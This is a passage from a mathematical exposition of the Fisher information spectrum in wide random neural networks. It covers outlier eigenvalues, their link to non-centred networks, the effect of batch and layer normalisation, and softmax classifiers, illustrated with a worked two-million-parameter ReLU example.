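∇f(n)·∇f(m) = Σₗ [Σᵢ δᵢˡ(n) δᵢˡ(m)] [Σⱼ hⱼˡ⁻¹(n) hⱼˡ⁻¹(m)].

In a wide network, the first bracket approaches a backward order parameter and the second approaches Mₗ₋₁ times a forward one. The inner product is therefore αMκ₁ when n = m and αMκ₂ when n ≠ m, with

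κ₁ = Σₗ Mₗ₋₁ q̃₁ˡ q̂₁ˡ⁻¹ / (αM),

κ₂ = Σₗ Mₗ₋₁ q̃₂ˡ q̂₂ˡ⁻¹ / (αM).

Neither constant depends on M, because Mₗ₋₁/M is a fixed ratio. The biases do not appear because the derivative with respect to a bias is δᵢˡ alone, without the sum over j that gives the factor Mₗ₋₁.

Both constants have a simple geometric meaning. The squared length of every gradient is αMκ₁, and the cosine of the angle between the gradients for any two different inputs is κ₂/κ₁. All N gradients thus have the same length, and every pair encloses the same angle. Since κ₂ is positive, they all lean towards a common direction, and this produces the large eigenvalue. (In a centred network κ₂ is zero, the common direction disappears, and smaller terms decide the result.)

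### The eigenvalues

For one output, the entries of the dual matrix F* are these inner products divided by N. F* therefore tends to αM/N times the N × N matrix K, which has κ₁ on the diagonal and κ₂ everywhere else. The error in each entry of F* is of order √M/N, smaller than the leading term by a factor of √M.

The eigenvalues of K need no random matrix theory. Multiplying K by the vector (1, 1, …, 1) adds up a row, so this vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ₁ + (N − 1)κ₂. For a vector whose entries sum to zero, the contributions of κ₂ cancel except for one missing term on the diagonal, which leaves the eigenvalue κ₁ − κ₂. There are N − 1 independent vectors of this kind. Multiplying by αM/N gives the non-zero eigenvalues of F to leading order:

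λ_max = α((N − 1)κ₂/N + κ₁/N)M, once,

α(κ₁ − κ₂)M/N, N − 1 times.

With C outputs, the dual matrix consists of C × C blocks, one for each pair of outputs. Each diagonal block equals the matrix above. The off-diagonal blocks contain only entries of order √M/N, because different outputs have independent output weights and their gradients are nearly orthogonal. The spectrum therefore repeats C times, and F has C eigenvalues close to λ_max.

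The mean eigenvalue m_λ is the trace of the dual matrix divided by P, and the mean squared eigenvalue s_λ is the sum of its squared entries divided by P. With P = αM², these are

m_λ = Cκ₁/M,

s_λ = αC((N − 1)κ₂²/N + κ₁²/N).

The mean eigenvalue shrinks like 1/M while the mean squared eigenvalue stays of order one, so a few eigenvalues must be very large. The formula for λ_max shows that the largest grow in proportion to M.

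These formulas assume that C stays fixed as M grows. If C grows in proportion to M, the small entries between different outputs add up, and Karakida and colleagues obtain only bounds on the largest eigenvalue, which is at least of order M and at most of order M². The mean still has the form Cκ₁/M, but it no longer shrinks with width.

### A network with two million parameters

This example uses the network from the first section (L = 3, M = 1,000, α = 2 and one output) with ReLU units, σ_w² = 2 and N = 100 samples. Without its biases, the network has 2,001,000 parameters.

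For the ReLU, E[φ(u)²] is half the variance of u, and E[φ′(u)²] is ½ because a unit is active half of the time. With σ_w² = 2 each of these halves cancels, so q̂₁ and q̃₁ equal 1 in every layer. The overlaps depend on the correlation c = q₂ˡ/q₁ˡ between the two values of u:

E[φ(u)φ(u′)] = q₁ˡ (√(1 − c²) + πc/2 + c arcsin c)/(2π),

E[φ′(u)φ′(u′)] = ¼ + arcsin(c)/(2π).

The second expression is the probability that a unit is active for both inputs.

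In the first hidden layer c = 0, so q̂₂¹ = 1/π ≈ 0.318. The inputs are orthogonal, but their signals overlap after this layer because ReLU outputs have a positive mean. In the second hidden layer c is therefore 0.318, which raises the overlap further. The probability that a unit there is active for both inputs is 0.302, so q̃₂² = 2 × 0.302 ≈ 0.603. In the first hidden layer this probability is ¼, so q̃₂¹ is half of q̃₂².

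| Layer | q̂₁ | q̂₂ | q̃₁ | q̃₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0.318 | 1 | 0.302 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.494 | 1 | 0.603 |
| 3 (output) | – | – | 1 | 1 |

Each layer of weights contributes the product of the backward value at its upper end and the forward value at its lower end:

κ₁ = ½(1·1 + 1·1 + 1·1) = 1.5,

κ₂ = ½(0.302·0 + 0.603·0.318 + 1·0.494) ≈ 0.343.

The mean eigenvalue is 1.5/1,000 = 0.0015. The largest is

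λ_max = 2(0.99 · 0.343 + 0.015) · 1,000 ≈ 709,

and the other 99 non-zero eigenvalues are about 2(1.5 − 0.343) · 1,000/100 ≈ 23.1 each. Together they make 709 + 99 · 23.1 ≈ 3,000. This agrees with the trace, which is αMκ₁ = 3,000. The remaining 2,000,900 eigenvalues are exactly zero. The mean square is 0.278, so the root mean square is 0.53, about 350 times the mean.

The 99 smaller eigenvalues are equal only to leading order. If the errors in the dual matrix behave like independent random entries, the semicircle law suggests a relative spread of order √(N/M), which is about 0.3 here. These eigenvalues should form a visible band around 23. The largest eigenvalue is much less sensitive to these errors because it is much larger than their combined effect.

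Doubling the width doubles λ_max, and with N fixed it also doubles the other 99 eigenvalues. The ratio between the largest eigenvalue and the others, about 31 here, therefore does not depend on the width. The ratio grows with the number of samples, because more samples divide the same trace among more eigenvalues while λ_max approaches a fixed value. At the original width, λ_max is 917 with 10 samples, 688 with 1,000, and 686 with unlimited data.

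Depth also raises λ_max. For N = 100, the example's λ_max is 335 with one hidden layer instead of two, and 1,090 with three. The initial variance matters more in deep networks. For a ReLU network without biases, changing σ_w² multiplies every term in κ₁ and κ₂ by (σ_w²/2)ᴸ⁻¹. Setting σ_w² = 4 therefore makes all eigenvalues of the example four times as large, but in a network with 20 layers of weights it makes them about 500,000 times as large. The theorems still hold there, since L is fixed while M goes to infinity, but with a constant this large, a quantity of "order one" can be far from 1.

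With unlimited data, the 1,000 output weights contribute 494 of the largest eigenvalue's 686, and the million second-layer weights contribute the other 192. The million first-layer weights contribute nothing, because different inputs have no overlap. The output weights contribute so much because the derivatives of the network's output with respect to them are the outputs of the last hidden layer, which are of order one, while the derivatives with respect to the other weights are of order 1/√M.

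### Directions of steepest change

In the dual matrix, the eigenvector of λ_max gives every sample the same weight. As shown earlier, multiplying this eigenvector by the gradient matrix B gives the matching eigenvector of F, which is therefore the sum of the gradients over all samples. Karakida, Akaho and Amari state this as a theorem in *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks* (2019). For large M, the C mean gradients E[∇f_k], one for each output, span the eigenspace of the largest eigenvalues.

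In the example, a step of length ε along the mean gradient raises every output by about √709 · ε ≈ 27ε. With ε = 0.01, the step is tiny compared with the weight vector, whose length is about 63, but it raises every output by about 0.27. That is considerable, since the outputs are typically about 1.4 in size. A step of the same length along one of the other 99 directions changes the outputs by amounts that sum to zero over the inputs and have a root mean square of only about 0.05.

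How far the large eigenvalues stand out when the number of samples grows with the width is a harder question. Suppose that N = M/γ with a fixed ratio γ. The leading term for the smaller eigenvalues, α(κ₁ − κ₂)γ, no longer grows with M, and the many small errors in the dual matrix become comparable to it. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, give bounds for the next eigenvalue λ′ after the C largest:

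γα(κ₁ − κ₂) + c₁ ≤ λ′ ≤ √((Cα²γ(κ₁ − κ₂)² + c₂)M),

where c₁ and c₂ are non-negative constants. The upper bound grows like √M, so for large M the C largest eigenvalues, which grow like M, leave all others behind.

The proof of the upper bound subtracts from each network output its average over the samples, which removes the mean gradients from F. The leading part of the remaining dual matrix has about CN equal eigenvalues, whose squares add up to Cα²γ(κ₁ − κ₂)²M. The errors contribute C²N² squared entries, each of order M/N², so their sum is also of order M. No eigenvalue can exceed the square root of the sum of all squared eigenvalues, which is of order √M. This bound also applies to the (C + 1)-th eigenvalue of the original F, because removing C directions from F cannot push the largest remaining eigenvalue below it.

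This bound is probably far from tight. For the example network with N = M = 1,000, and with c₁ and c₂ left out, it allows values from 2.3 to 73. Karakida and colleagues simulated networks with these settings at several widths and found that the largest eigenvalue after the subtraction stayed of order one. The bound also depends on how quickly the backward order parameters converge. The supplement to *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks* shows that if their errors shrink like M⁻q, with q at most ½, the upper bound is of order M¹⁻q. Simulations there gave q = ½, which produces the √M in the bound. Any positive q would separate the outliers from the other eigenvalues.

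### Is it only a matter of counting?

One could object that most eigenvalues are small only because, as the first section showed, F has at most CN non-zero eigenvalues whatever the network computes.

For small N the objection is correct, but the trace of F does not depend on N. Adding samples can turn zero eigenvalues into positive ones only by dividing the same total among more of them. Karakida and colleagues make this precise with Markov's inequality. If n eigenvalues are at least k, they contribute at least nk to the trace, and the trace is αCκ₁M. Hence

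number of eigenvalues ≥ k is at most min(αCκ₁M/k, CN).

With unlimited data, only the first limit applies. In the example, at most 3,000 of the two million eigenvalues can then be 1 or larger, and at most 300 can be 10 or larger. In general, the number of eigenvalues of order one grows at most in proportion to M, while the number of parameters grows in proportion to M².

The second moment rules out a perfectly even spectrum, with every eigenvalue equal to 0.0015, which this corollary alone would allow. With unlimited data, the second moment equals ακ₂² ≈ 0.235, about 100,000 times its value for an even spectrum. The largest eigenvalue accounts for 686 of the trace of 3,000, but the three statistics don't determine how the other 2,314 is distributed. The theorems would allow it to come from a few thousand eigenvalues near 1 or from two million near 0.001.

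### Simulations with random inputs

Karakida and colleagues tested the formulas on tanh, ReLU and linear networks with L = 3, equal widths, one output and N = 100 Gaussian inputs. They drew 100 random networks for each setting. The variances (σ_w², σ_b²) were (3, 0.64) for tanh, (2, 0.1) for ReLU and (1, 0.1) for linear networks. All three statistics agreed very well with the theory at large widths, and the mean agreed even at small ones. The formulas also held when they varied N and fixed the width at 1,000, or at 300 for one set of tanh networks.

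The values differ a good deal between networks. At M = 1,000, the formulas give a largest eigenvalue of about 827 for this ReLU network and 330 for the linear one. The linear case is easy to check by hand. The backward values are all 1, the forward overlaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and κ₂ = ½(0 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15. The overlap comes entirely from the biases, which add the same random number to a unit's value for every input.

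*Pathological spectra* shows the outliers in a simulation of tanh networks with ten outputs, M = 200 and N = 100. A histogram of the eigenvalues of 100 random networks has two separate groups, and removing the ten largest eigenvalues of each network eliminates the upper group. The upper group lies around the predicted λ_max, with some spread because the width is finite.

These experiments test whether the infinite-width theory is accurate at widths of a few hundred or a thousand. They do not test the assumption about the data, since the inputs were random Gaussian vectors, as in the theorems. That assumption makes every pair of inputs equally dissimilar, so K contains only two different numbers. Karakida and colleagues note that the recurrences can start from other values of q̂₁⁰ and q̂₂⁰. If every pair of inputs in the worked example had correlation 0.5, perhaps because of a shared mean,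 λ_max would rise from 709 to about 1,370, and the other 99 eigenvalues would fall from 23 to about 16. In a set of photographs, however, some pairs are much more alike than others, so no single overlap describes them all.

### Why the same weights can count as independent

The recurrences for the backward order parameters treat the weights in the backward pass as a fresh random draw, independent of the forward ones. This is not strictly true, because both passes use the same weights. The chain rule for δˡ multiplies Wˡ⁺¹ by δˡ⁺¹, which contains φ′(uˡ⁺¹), and uˡ⁺¹ was computed from Wˡ⁺¹, so the weights and the derivatives they multiply are dependent. Schoenholz and colleagues ignored this dependence, a simplification later called the gradient independence assumption, and their predictions matched simulations. Karakida and colleagues adopted the assumption for all their theorems.

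Yang (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, proved that the shortcut gives the correct limit under two conditions. The weak derivative of the activation function must not grow faster than some polynomial, and the output weights must have mean zero and be independent of all other weights. A weak derivative may have jumps, so the ReLU meets the first condition, as do tanh and nearly every other activation function in use. Karakida and colleagues' random initialisation meets the second. Yang says that this result makes their calculation rigorous.

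Yang's *Tensor Programs II* (2020) uses a small example to explain why the output weights affect whether a hidden weight matrix and its transpose can be treated as independent. Every unit of the first hidden layer outputs 1. A random matrix W, whose entries have mean zero and variance 1/M, connects this layer to a second hidden layer with activation φ(u) = u², and the network outputs the average of the second layer. Up to a factor of 1/M, the derivative with respect to the first layer's outputs is 2WᵀWh, where h is the vector of ones. If Wᵀ and W were independent, the entries of 2WᵀWh would average zero. They actually average 2, because each diagonal entry of WᵀW is a sum of M squares with mean 1/M each.

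If the plain average is replaced by a sum with random output weights v, each of those squares is multiplied by a factor vⱼ, which is positive as often as negative, so the average is zero again. Any path on which W could interact with its own transpose passes through the output weights, whose random signs cancel the effect. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) gives another proof for fully connected networks, in which the dependence is proportional to the average diagonal entry of a weight matrix, and this average tends to zero.

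The proof applies to a fixed depth, so it does not justify letting the number of layers go to infinity afterwards. It also applies to a fixed, finite set of inputs, whereas Karakida and colleagues let N grow with M. This second limitation matters little for the mean, the second moment and the largest eigenvalue. If each entry of the dual matrix has an error much smaller than M/N, uniformly over all pairs of inputs, then all N² errors together shift an eigenvalue by much less than M. The √M bound on the next eigenvalue is harder to justify, because the errors are as large as the eigenvalue being bounded. That bound still depends on the independence assumption or on the measured convergence rate.

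### The Fisher–Rao norm

Karakida and colleagues also used κ₁ to evaluate the Fisher–Rao norm, θᵀFθ, where θ contains the weights. Tengyuan Liang and colleagues had proposed it in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) as a measure of a network's capacity, meaning the range of functions it can fit, and had conjectured from experiments that it does not depend on the width. For equal widths, the theorem of Karakida and colleagues gives the average

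σ_w²(L − 1)Cκ₁,

which indeed contains no M. For unequal widths they give an upper bound of the same kind.

However, the theorem's value seems too small. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive factor multiplies the output f by the same factor. So if each weight in a layer is multiplied by the derivative of f with respect to that weight, the products sum to f. Summing over all L layers gives θ·∇f = Lf, so the norm is L² times the mean squared output. In the worked example this is 9 · 2 = 18, while the theorem gives 2 · 2 · 1.5 = 6. The proof treats F as independent of the weights that multiply it, which leaves out the products between different layers. Those products account for the missing 12. The correct value does not depend on the width either, so the conjecture still holds for these networks.

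## Why do the one-hidden-layer and the deep results look so different?

Pennington and Worah's formulas place the edges of the Fisher spectrum at 0.086 and 7.51 for a network with error-function units, at any width. Karakida and colleagues find that the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to the width while the mean shrinks towards zero. At width M = 1,000, both theories describe networks with about two million parameters, but the mean eigenvalue is 1.11 in the square error-function network and 0.0015 in the ReLU example, where the largest eigenvalue is 709.

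The two theories don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about the network and the data.

| | One-hidden-layer theory | Deep theory |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of weights | 2 | any fixed number L |
| Outputs | M | a fixed number C |
| Biases | none | allowed |
| Gaussian average of the activation function | zero | usually not zero |
| Samples | unlimited | any number N |
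| Result | full density | mean, mean square and largest eigenvalue |

Changing these assumptions one at a time shows that depth matters little. The means differ because of the number of outputs, the outlier comes from the biases and activation functions, and the amount of data affects all the other non-zero eigenvalues.

### Outputs and the mean eigenvalue

The trace of F is the sum of all squared derivatives of the outputs, averaged over the inputs. Take a linear network without biases, with M inputs, M hidden units, M outputs and weights of variance 1/M. A first-layer weight influences all M outputs, each through an output weight of variance 1/M, so its squared derivatives sum to about 1. A second-layer weight influences only one output, and the derivative is the activation of a hidden unit, whose mean square is also about 1. Each of the 2M² weights therefore contributes 1, the trace is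 2M², and the mean eigenvalue is 1, as Pennington and Worah found.

The deep theory gives the same mean if P includes the output layer. For one hidden layer, α = 1 and κ₁ = 1 + 1 = 2, so the trace αCκ₁M equals 2M² when C = M. The constant α excludes the output layer because that layer has only CM weights when the number of outputs is fixed. With M outputs, the layer has M² weights, which doubles P from M² to 2M² and makes the mean 1. Karakida and colleagues keep the formula Cκ₁/M for this case without the correction, which would give a mean of 2.

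The agreement extends to nonlinear networks. For every activation function that the exact theorem covers, κ₁ = η + η′, and dividing the trace by 2M² gives ½(η + η′), the first moment in Pennington and Worah's theory.

If the linear network has one output instead of M, the trace falls to 2M while the number of weights is still about M², so the mean eigenvalue is about 2/M. Having few outputs therefore makes the mean small, whether or not the network is deep.

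### Centring and the outlier

The number of outputs does not explain the largest eigenvalue. Couto and colleagues studied linear networks with one hidden layer, one output and unlimited data. In these networks, each non-zero eigenvalue of F is the squared length of W₂ plus an eigenvalue of W₁ᵀW₁. With M inputs, M hidden units and the weight variances used above, the squared length is about 1 and the eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁ go up to 4, so the largest eigenvalue of F is about 5 at every width. The mean eigenvalue is small, as in the deep theory, but the spectrum is bounded, as in the shallow theory.

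Giving the network's hidden units biases with variance 0.1 raises both the overlap q̂₂¹ and κ₂ from 0 to 0.1. With unlimited data, the largest eigenvalue is ακ₂M, or about 100 for M = 1,000 and 200 for M = 2,000.

*The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks* introduces the distinction that matters here. A network is non-centred if it has biases or if its activation function has a nonzero average over a standard Gaussian input. Otherwise it is centred, and κ₂ is zero. To see why, suppose that the signals from two inputs have no overlap in some layer of a centred network. The values of u that they produce in the next layer are uncorrelated, and since they are Gaussian, they are independent. Hence

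E[φ(u)φ(u′)] = E[φ(u)]² = 0,

and the next layer has no overlap either. Independent Gaussian inputs start with no overlap, so none ever appears. Every term of κ₂ contains a forward overlap, so κ₂ = 0.

φ must average to zero at the variance that u has in the network. Odd functions such as tanh and the error function do so at every variance. The average of the shifted ReLU is (√q − 1)/√(2π) for a Gaussian input of variance q, which is zero only if q = 1. This holds in Pennington and Worah's network, but in a deep network with a different initial variance, the same activation function can produce an outlier. A centred network need not have an odd activation function, although Karakida and colleagues suggest in their first paper that it must. For example, x² − 1 is even and averages to zero at q = 1.

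Depth alone doesn't create the outlier. If the example network with three layers of weights and M = 1,000 has linear units, σ_w² = 1, no biases and unlimited data, the non-zero eigenvalues of F are those of a sum of three matrices, one for each layer of weights. The largest eigenvalues of these matrices are about 1, 4 and 6.75, so the largest eigenvalue of the sum is below 12 and does not grow with the width. For nonlinear centred networks of any depth, Karakida and colleagues say only that the outlier "may disappear", because their theorems exclude the case κ₂ = 0.

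### Plain ReLU in the shallow network

Pennington and Worah remark that their result "would hold for |x| and Relu functions". The remark concerns differentiability, since φ needs only a weak derivative and both functions have one. But the theorem also requires φ to average to zero, and neither function does.

A square network with the plain ReLU has outliers too. Its second-layer block F₂₂ consists of one copy of the matrix of average products of hidden-unit outputs for each of the M outputs. Takeuchi and colleagues study the same kind of matrix in their ReLU model. For M = 1,000, each copy's largest eigenvalue is about M/(2π) ≈ 159. The largest eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix are at least as large as those of any of its diagonal blocks, so F has at least 1,000 eigenvalues of about 159 or more.

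These are only 0.05% of the two million eigenvalues, and the fraction shrinks as the network widens, so they would not appear in a limiting density. However, they add M/(8π²) to the mean squared eigenvalue. This term is about 13 at this width and grows without bound as the width increases. The moments that Pennington and Worah use to derive the density would therefore diverge, so their method needs the zero-average condition.

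### Limited data

A centred network can still have large eigenvalues if there are few samples. With κ₂ = 0, the formula for the largest eigenvalue reduces to ακ₁M/N, which grows with the width when N is fixed. In the square linear network with M = 1,000 and N = 100, at most CN = 100,000 eigenvalues are non-zero and the trace is two million, so the non-zero eigenvalues average at least 20. The upper edge for unlimited data is 8. The fixed bounds of the shallow theory therefore hold only if the number of samples grows at least in proportion to the width.

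Once N is that large, the order parameters no longer determine the spectrum of a centred network. In the square linear network, for example, the mean squared eigenvalue is 3 for unlimited data, and all of it comes from entries of the dual matrix that connect different inputs. The leading term of each such entry is zero because κ₂ = 0, which leaves only the random errors of relative size 1/√M that the deep theory neglects. There are so many of these errors that their squares add up to the full value. Karakida and colleagues note that these lower-order terms depend on the ratio of N to M, but do not study them. Calculating the resulting density requires random matrix theory, which is why Pennington and Worah had to count graphs while the deep theory needs only a short recurrence.

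### What each analysis leaves out

Besides the restrictions in the table, the shallow theorem requires inputs without structure or a shared mean. A centred network avoids the outlier only if its inputs are centred as well. If every pair of inputs has correlation 0.5, for example, the linear network with one hidden layer and one output has κ₂ = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and for M = 1,000 its largest eigenvalue is about 1,000 instead of 5.

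The main limit of the deep theory is that it yields three statistics instead of a density. In *Pathological spectra*, Karakida and colleagues say that further progress requires extending random matrix theory to deep networks, especially for the part of the spectrum that remains after normalisation removes the outliers. Their theory also requires a fixed depth and a fixed number of outputs.

Karakida and colleagues prove all their theorems for fully connected layers. They expect the same approach to work for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions of an image, and residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. Both would need different recurrences, and the order parameters of residual networks diverge at extreme depth.

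### Removing the common direction

If a common direction of the gradients causes the outliers, removing that direction should remove them. One way to test this is batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales a unit's values to have mean zero and variance one over the samples. Karakida and colleagues first considered the shift alone, applied only to the outputs. This shift removes the mean gradients from F, and is the same subtraction they used to bound the eigenvalue after the C outliers.

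For a non-centred network with independent Gaussian inputs, the mean eigenvalue becomes

m_λ = (1 − 1/N)(κ₁ − κ₂)C/M,

and for a fixed number of at least two samples, the largest eigenvalue becomes

λ_max = α(κ₁ − κ₂)M/N.

In the ReLU example with N = 100, the mean eigenvalue falls from 0.0015 to 0.00115 and the largest from 709 to 23. But the largest eigenvalue still doubles when the width doubles. Its growth slows only if N increases in proportion to M, which is the case where the √M bound applies.

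Part of this result follows from algebra, because subtracting the mean gradients necessarily removes their directions. The more informative finding is that no other eigenvalue grows in proportion to M.

Full batch normalisation also divides each output by its standard deviation over the samples, which changes only the constants in the formulas. In the ReLU example, the variance of the output over the samples is about 2(1 − 0.494) ≈ 1.01, so the division changes almost nothing, and nearly all of the effect of batch normalisation comes from subtracting the mean.

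### Larger learning rates

Karakida and colleagues then checked whether removing the outliers allows larger learning rates. They trained ReLU networks of various widths for 1,000 steps of gradient descent, with L = 3, one output, 1,000 Gaussian inputs and (σ_w², σ_b²) = (4, 1). The labels came from randomly generated teacher networks. Without normalisation, sufficiently wide networks diverged when the learning rate exceeded 2/λ_max, a limit that shrinks as the width grows. With mean subtraction, much larger learning rates worked, and the usable range did not depend on the width.

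For M = 1,000, these variances give κ₁ = 7.25 and κ₂ ≈ 2.33, so the predicted λ_max is about 4,670 and the learning rate must stay below 0.0004. After mean subtraction, the lower bound on the largest eigenvalue is about 9.8, which would allow a learning rate of up to 0.2, but the true limit may be smaller because the eigenvalue may exceed this bound. With 1,000 samples, the independence from width also ends once M is much larger than N, because the formula for fixed N then applies and the permissible learning rate falls again.

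These experiments subtracted the mean over the whole training set. In practice, batch normalisation uses the mean over a small batch, which varies from step to step, and one NeurIPS referee asked whether the analysis could be adapted to this. Another referee objected that F at initialisation is not the Hessian, so a smaller largest eigenvalue of F does not prove that the loss is less sharply curved. The training experiment only partly answers this objection, because it shows the benefit for one family of networks with artificial data and does not measure the Hessian.

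### Normalisation elsewhere in the network

If the explanation is right, normalisation in the wrong place should leave the outliers alone. Karakida and colleagues applied batch normalisation to every hidden layer, before the activation function, and left the output layer unchanged. For non-negative activation functions, which include the ReLU, they proved that

λ_max ≥ M_{L−1} [(N − 1)q̂₂/N + q̂₁/N],

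where q̂₁ and q̂₂ are the forward order parameters of the last hidden layer under normalisation. The bound uses only the derivatives with respect to the output weights, which are simply the outputs of that layer. For the ReLU, q̂₁ = ½, and q̂₂ approaches 1/(2π) for many samples. With 1,000 units in the last hidden layer and N = 100, the largest eigenvalue is at least 160, and the bound doubles with the width.

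The normalisation fails because it comes before the ReLU. It gives u a mean of zero, but the ReLU's output is non-negative and has a positive mean, so the signals from different inputs overlap again. The same reasoning suggests that an odd function such as tanh would behave differently, because the normalisation cancels the biases in the hidden layers and an odd function creates no new overlap. The theorem does not cover this case. Karakida and colleagues also warn that batch normalisation in all layers makes gradients explode in extremely deep networks, which could produce large eigenvalues unrelated to width.

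Layer normalisation subtracts a different mean. For each input, it shifts and rescales a layer's values to have mean zero and variance one across its units. Karakida and colleagues applied it to every layer, including the output. They found that the largest eigenvalue still grows in proportion to M for a non-centred network with more than two outputs, under the gradient independence assumption.

Each row of the dual matrix corresponds to a pair of an output and an input. The eigenvectors of the C outliers are constant over the inputs but can have a different value for each output. Subtracting the mean over the outputs therefore removes only the direction in which all outputs have the same value, leaving C − 1 directions. The subsequent rescaling does not eliminate the growth with width either.

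When a network has only two outputs, layer normalisation always sets one to 1 and the other to −1, so small weight changes affect neither and F is zero. Batch normalisation of the outputs has the same effect when there are only two samples.

### Three meanings of "universal"

Karakida and colleagues call their statistics universal because one set of formulas covers many architectures, even though the spectra differ. Centred networks are an important exception. Other papers on random networks use "universal" for different properties.

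In random matrix theory, "macroscopic universality" means that the limiting spectral density of a large matrix does not depend on the distribution of its individual entries. The semicircle law, for example, holds for many matrices with non-Gaussian entries. In *On Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks*, Pastur and Slavin (2020) proved a result of this kind for the matrix of derivatives of a deep untrained network's last-layer outputs with respect to its inputs. In the limit of large width at fixed depth, the distribution of this matrix's singular values is the same for all independent, identically distributed weights with mean zero, a given variance and a finite fourth moment. The proof requires a bounded, continuously differentiable activation function with a bounded derivative, which excludes the ReLU.

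This matters in practice because common initialisation schemes often draw weights from uniform or truncated distributions. *Neural Spectral Capacity* (2026) uses the corresponding property of the Marchenko–Pastur law to score architectures without generating any weights. The score of a weight matrix depends only on its dimensions and the variance of its entries. Schemes often use different variances, so the score can still change with the scheme.

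Pastur and Slavin's theorem does not apply to F, which contains derivatives with respect to the parameters. Karakida and colleagues nevertheless expect their formulas to hold for non-Gaussian weights, since the central limit theorem requires only independent weights with finite variances. Their experiments used Gaussian weights.

A third meaning concerns the distances between neighbouring eigenvalues. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* calls this scale microscopic. After rescaling so that the average distance is one, many kinds of large symmetric random matrices have the same distribution of distances, approximately

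p(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4).

This formula, the Wigner surmise, gives very small distances a low probability, as if neighbouring eigenvalues repelled each other. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, found such local statistics in the Hessians of several network architectures. Because the rescaling removes the local density of eigenvalues, two networks can share this distribution even if one has an outlier that grows with the width and the other has none.

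## Does the pattern hold for classification, for single layers and for the neural tangent kernel?

The results so far for deep networks concern the squared loss, the weights of all layers together and one way of scaling those weights. In *Pathological spectra*, Karakida and colleagues vary each of these. The large eigenvalues also appear in classifiers and in most single layers, but their growth with width depends on how the weights are scaled.

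### The Fisher matrix of a classifier

A classifier with C classes converts its outputs f_k into probabilities g_k with the softmax function, g_k = exp(f_k)/Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). Its usual training loss is the cross-entropy, which is −log g_k for the correct class k, averaged over the inputs.

The probability model behind this loss draws one class at random with probabilities g₁, …, g_C. If the vector y has a 1 for the drawn class and zeros elsewhere, the gradient of the log-probability is Σₖ (y_k − g_k)∇f_k. For the squared loss, the corresponding differences were independent with variance one. Here they are correlated, because drawing one class excludes the others. For the n-th input, their covariance matrix is

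Q_n = diag(g(n)) − g(n)g(n)ᵀ,

and the Fisher matrix becomes

F_cross = (1/N) Σₙ Σₖ,ₖ′ Q_n(k,k′) ∇f_k(n) ∇f_k′(n)ᵀ.

This matrix reduces to F when Q_n is the identity. As before, the Hessian of the loss is this matrix plus a residual term, which now contains the errors g_k − y_k.

For wide non-centred networks with Gaussian inputs, the statistics of F_cross are

m_λ = β₁κ₁/M,

s_λ = α(β₂κ₂² + β₃κ₁²/N),

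β₄λ_max(F) ≤ λ_max ≤ √(αs_λ) M,

where λ_max(F) is the largest eigenvalue for the squared loss. Karakida and colleagues write the four coefficients out in terms of the probabilities, but traces are shorter:

β₁ = (1/N) Σₙ tr Q_n = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ Σₖ g_k(n)²,

β₂ = (1/N²) Σₙ≠ₘ tr(Q_nQ_m),

β₃ = (1/N) Σₙ tr(Q_n²),

β₄ = the largest value, over the classes k, of (1/N) Σₙ g_k(n)(1 − g_k(n)).

The published formula for the mean has an extra factor of C, which seems to be a mistake. The trace of F_cross is αMκ₁β₁, and dividing it by αM² leaves no C. The case of equal probabilities, where every g_k is 1/C, confirms this. The eigenvalues of Q_n are then at most 1/C, so each eigenvalue of F_cross is at most 1/C times the corresponding eigenvalue of F. The mean is therefore at most κ₁/M, whereas the published formula gives (C − 1)κ₁/M.

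No eigenvalue of Q_n exceeds ½, so the softmax at least halves every eigenvalue of F, but it does not change how they scale with the width. The coefficients differ from one random network to the next, because averaging over a handful of outputs leaves random variation that averaging over a wide layer would remove. In simulations of tanh, ReLU and linear networks with ten classes and 100 inputs, the formulas agreed with the measured statistics at large widths.

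### Why the outliers spread apart

For the squared loss, F has C equal outliers in the space of the mean gradients. Within this space, F_cross acts like λ_max(F) times the C × C matrix Q̄, the average of Q_n over the inputs. With many samples, the outliers of F_cross are therefore close to λ_max(F) times the eigenvalues of Q̄, which are generally unequal.

They would be equal if all classes were equally likely, but a random network assigns some classes higher probability than others. In the ReLU example, each output has variance 2 over random draws of the weights, and about half of this variance is common to all inputs, so the same classes tend to get higher probability whatever the input.

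Suppose that the example network has three classes instead of one output and assigns them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for every input. Then

Q̄ = [0.21, −0.14, −0.07; −0.14, 0.16, −0.02; −0.07, −0.02, 0.09],

with eigenvalues of about 0.334, 0.126 and 0. For the squared loss, F would have three outliers at 709. F_cross has one at 237 and one at 89, and the theorem's bounds on the larger one are 149 and 266. The lower bound uses only the largest diagonal entry of Q̄. The largest eigenvalue of Q̄ would give a better bound.

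The third outlier has disappeared because adding the same number to all outputs leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The rows of every Q_n therefore sum to zero, as do those of Q̄, so Q̄ has at most C − 1 non-zero eigenvalues for any number of classes C. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on f₁ − f₂, and a single outlier remains.

Karakida and colleagues nevertheless give a proof that the C largest eigenvalues are all of order M. This is true for a fixed number of samples N, because all the non-zero eigenvalues then grow with the width. But when N grows in proportion to M, the last step of the proof seems to fail for the C-th eigenvalue. That step assumes that a single mean gradient can be chosen as the test direction, but the only direction left may be the sum of all the mean gradients, along which Q̄ vanishes. The C-th eigenvalue is then at most of order √M, by the argument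 that bounds the eigenvalues of F below its outliers. The correct number of outliers is C − 1. As with the squared loss, subtracting each output's mean over the samples removes them.

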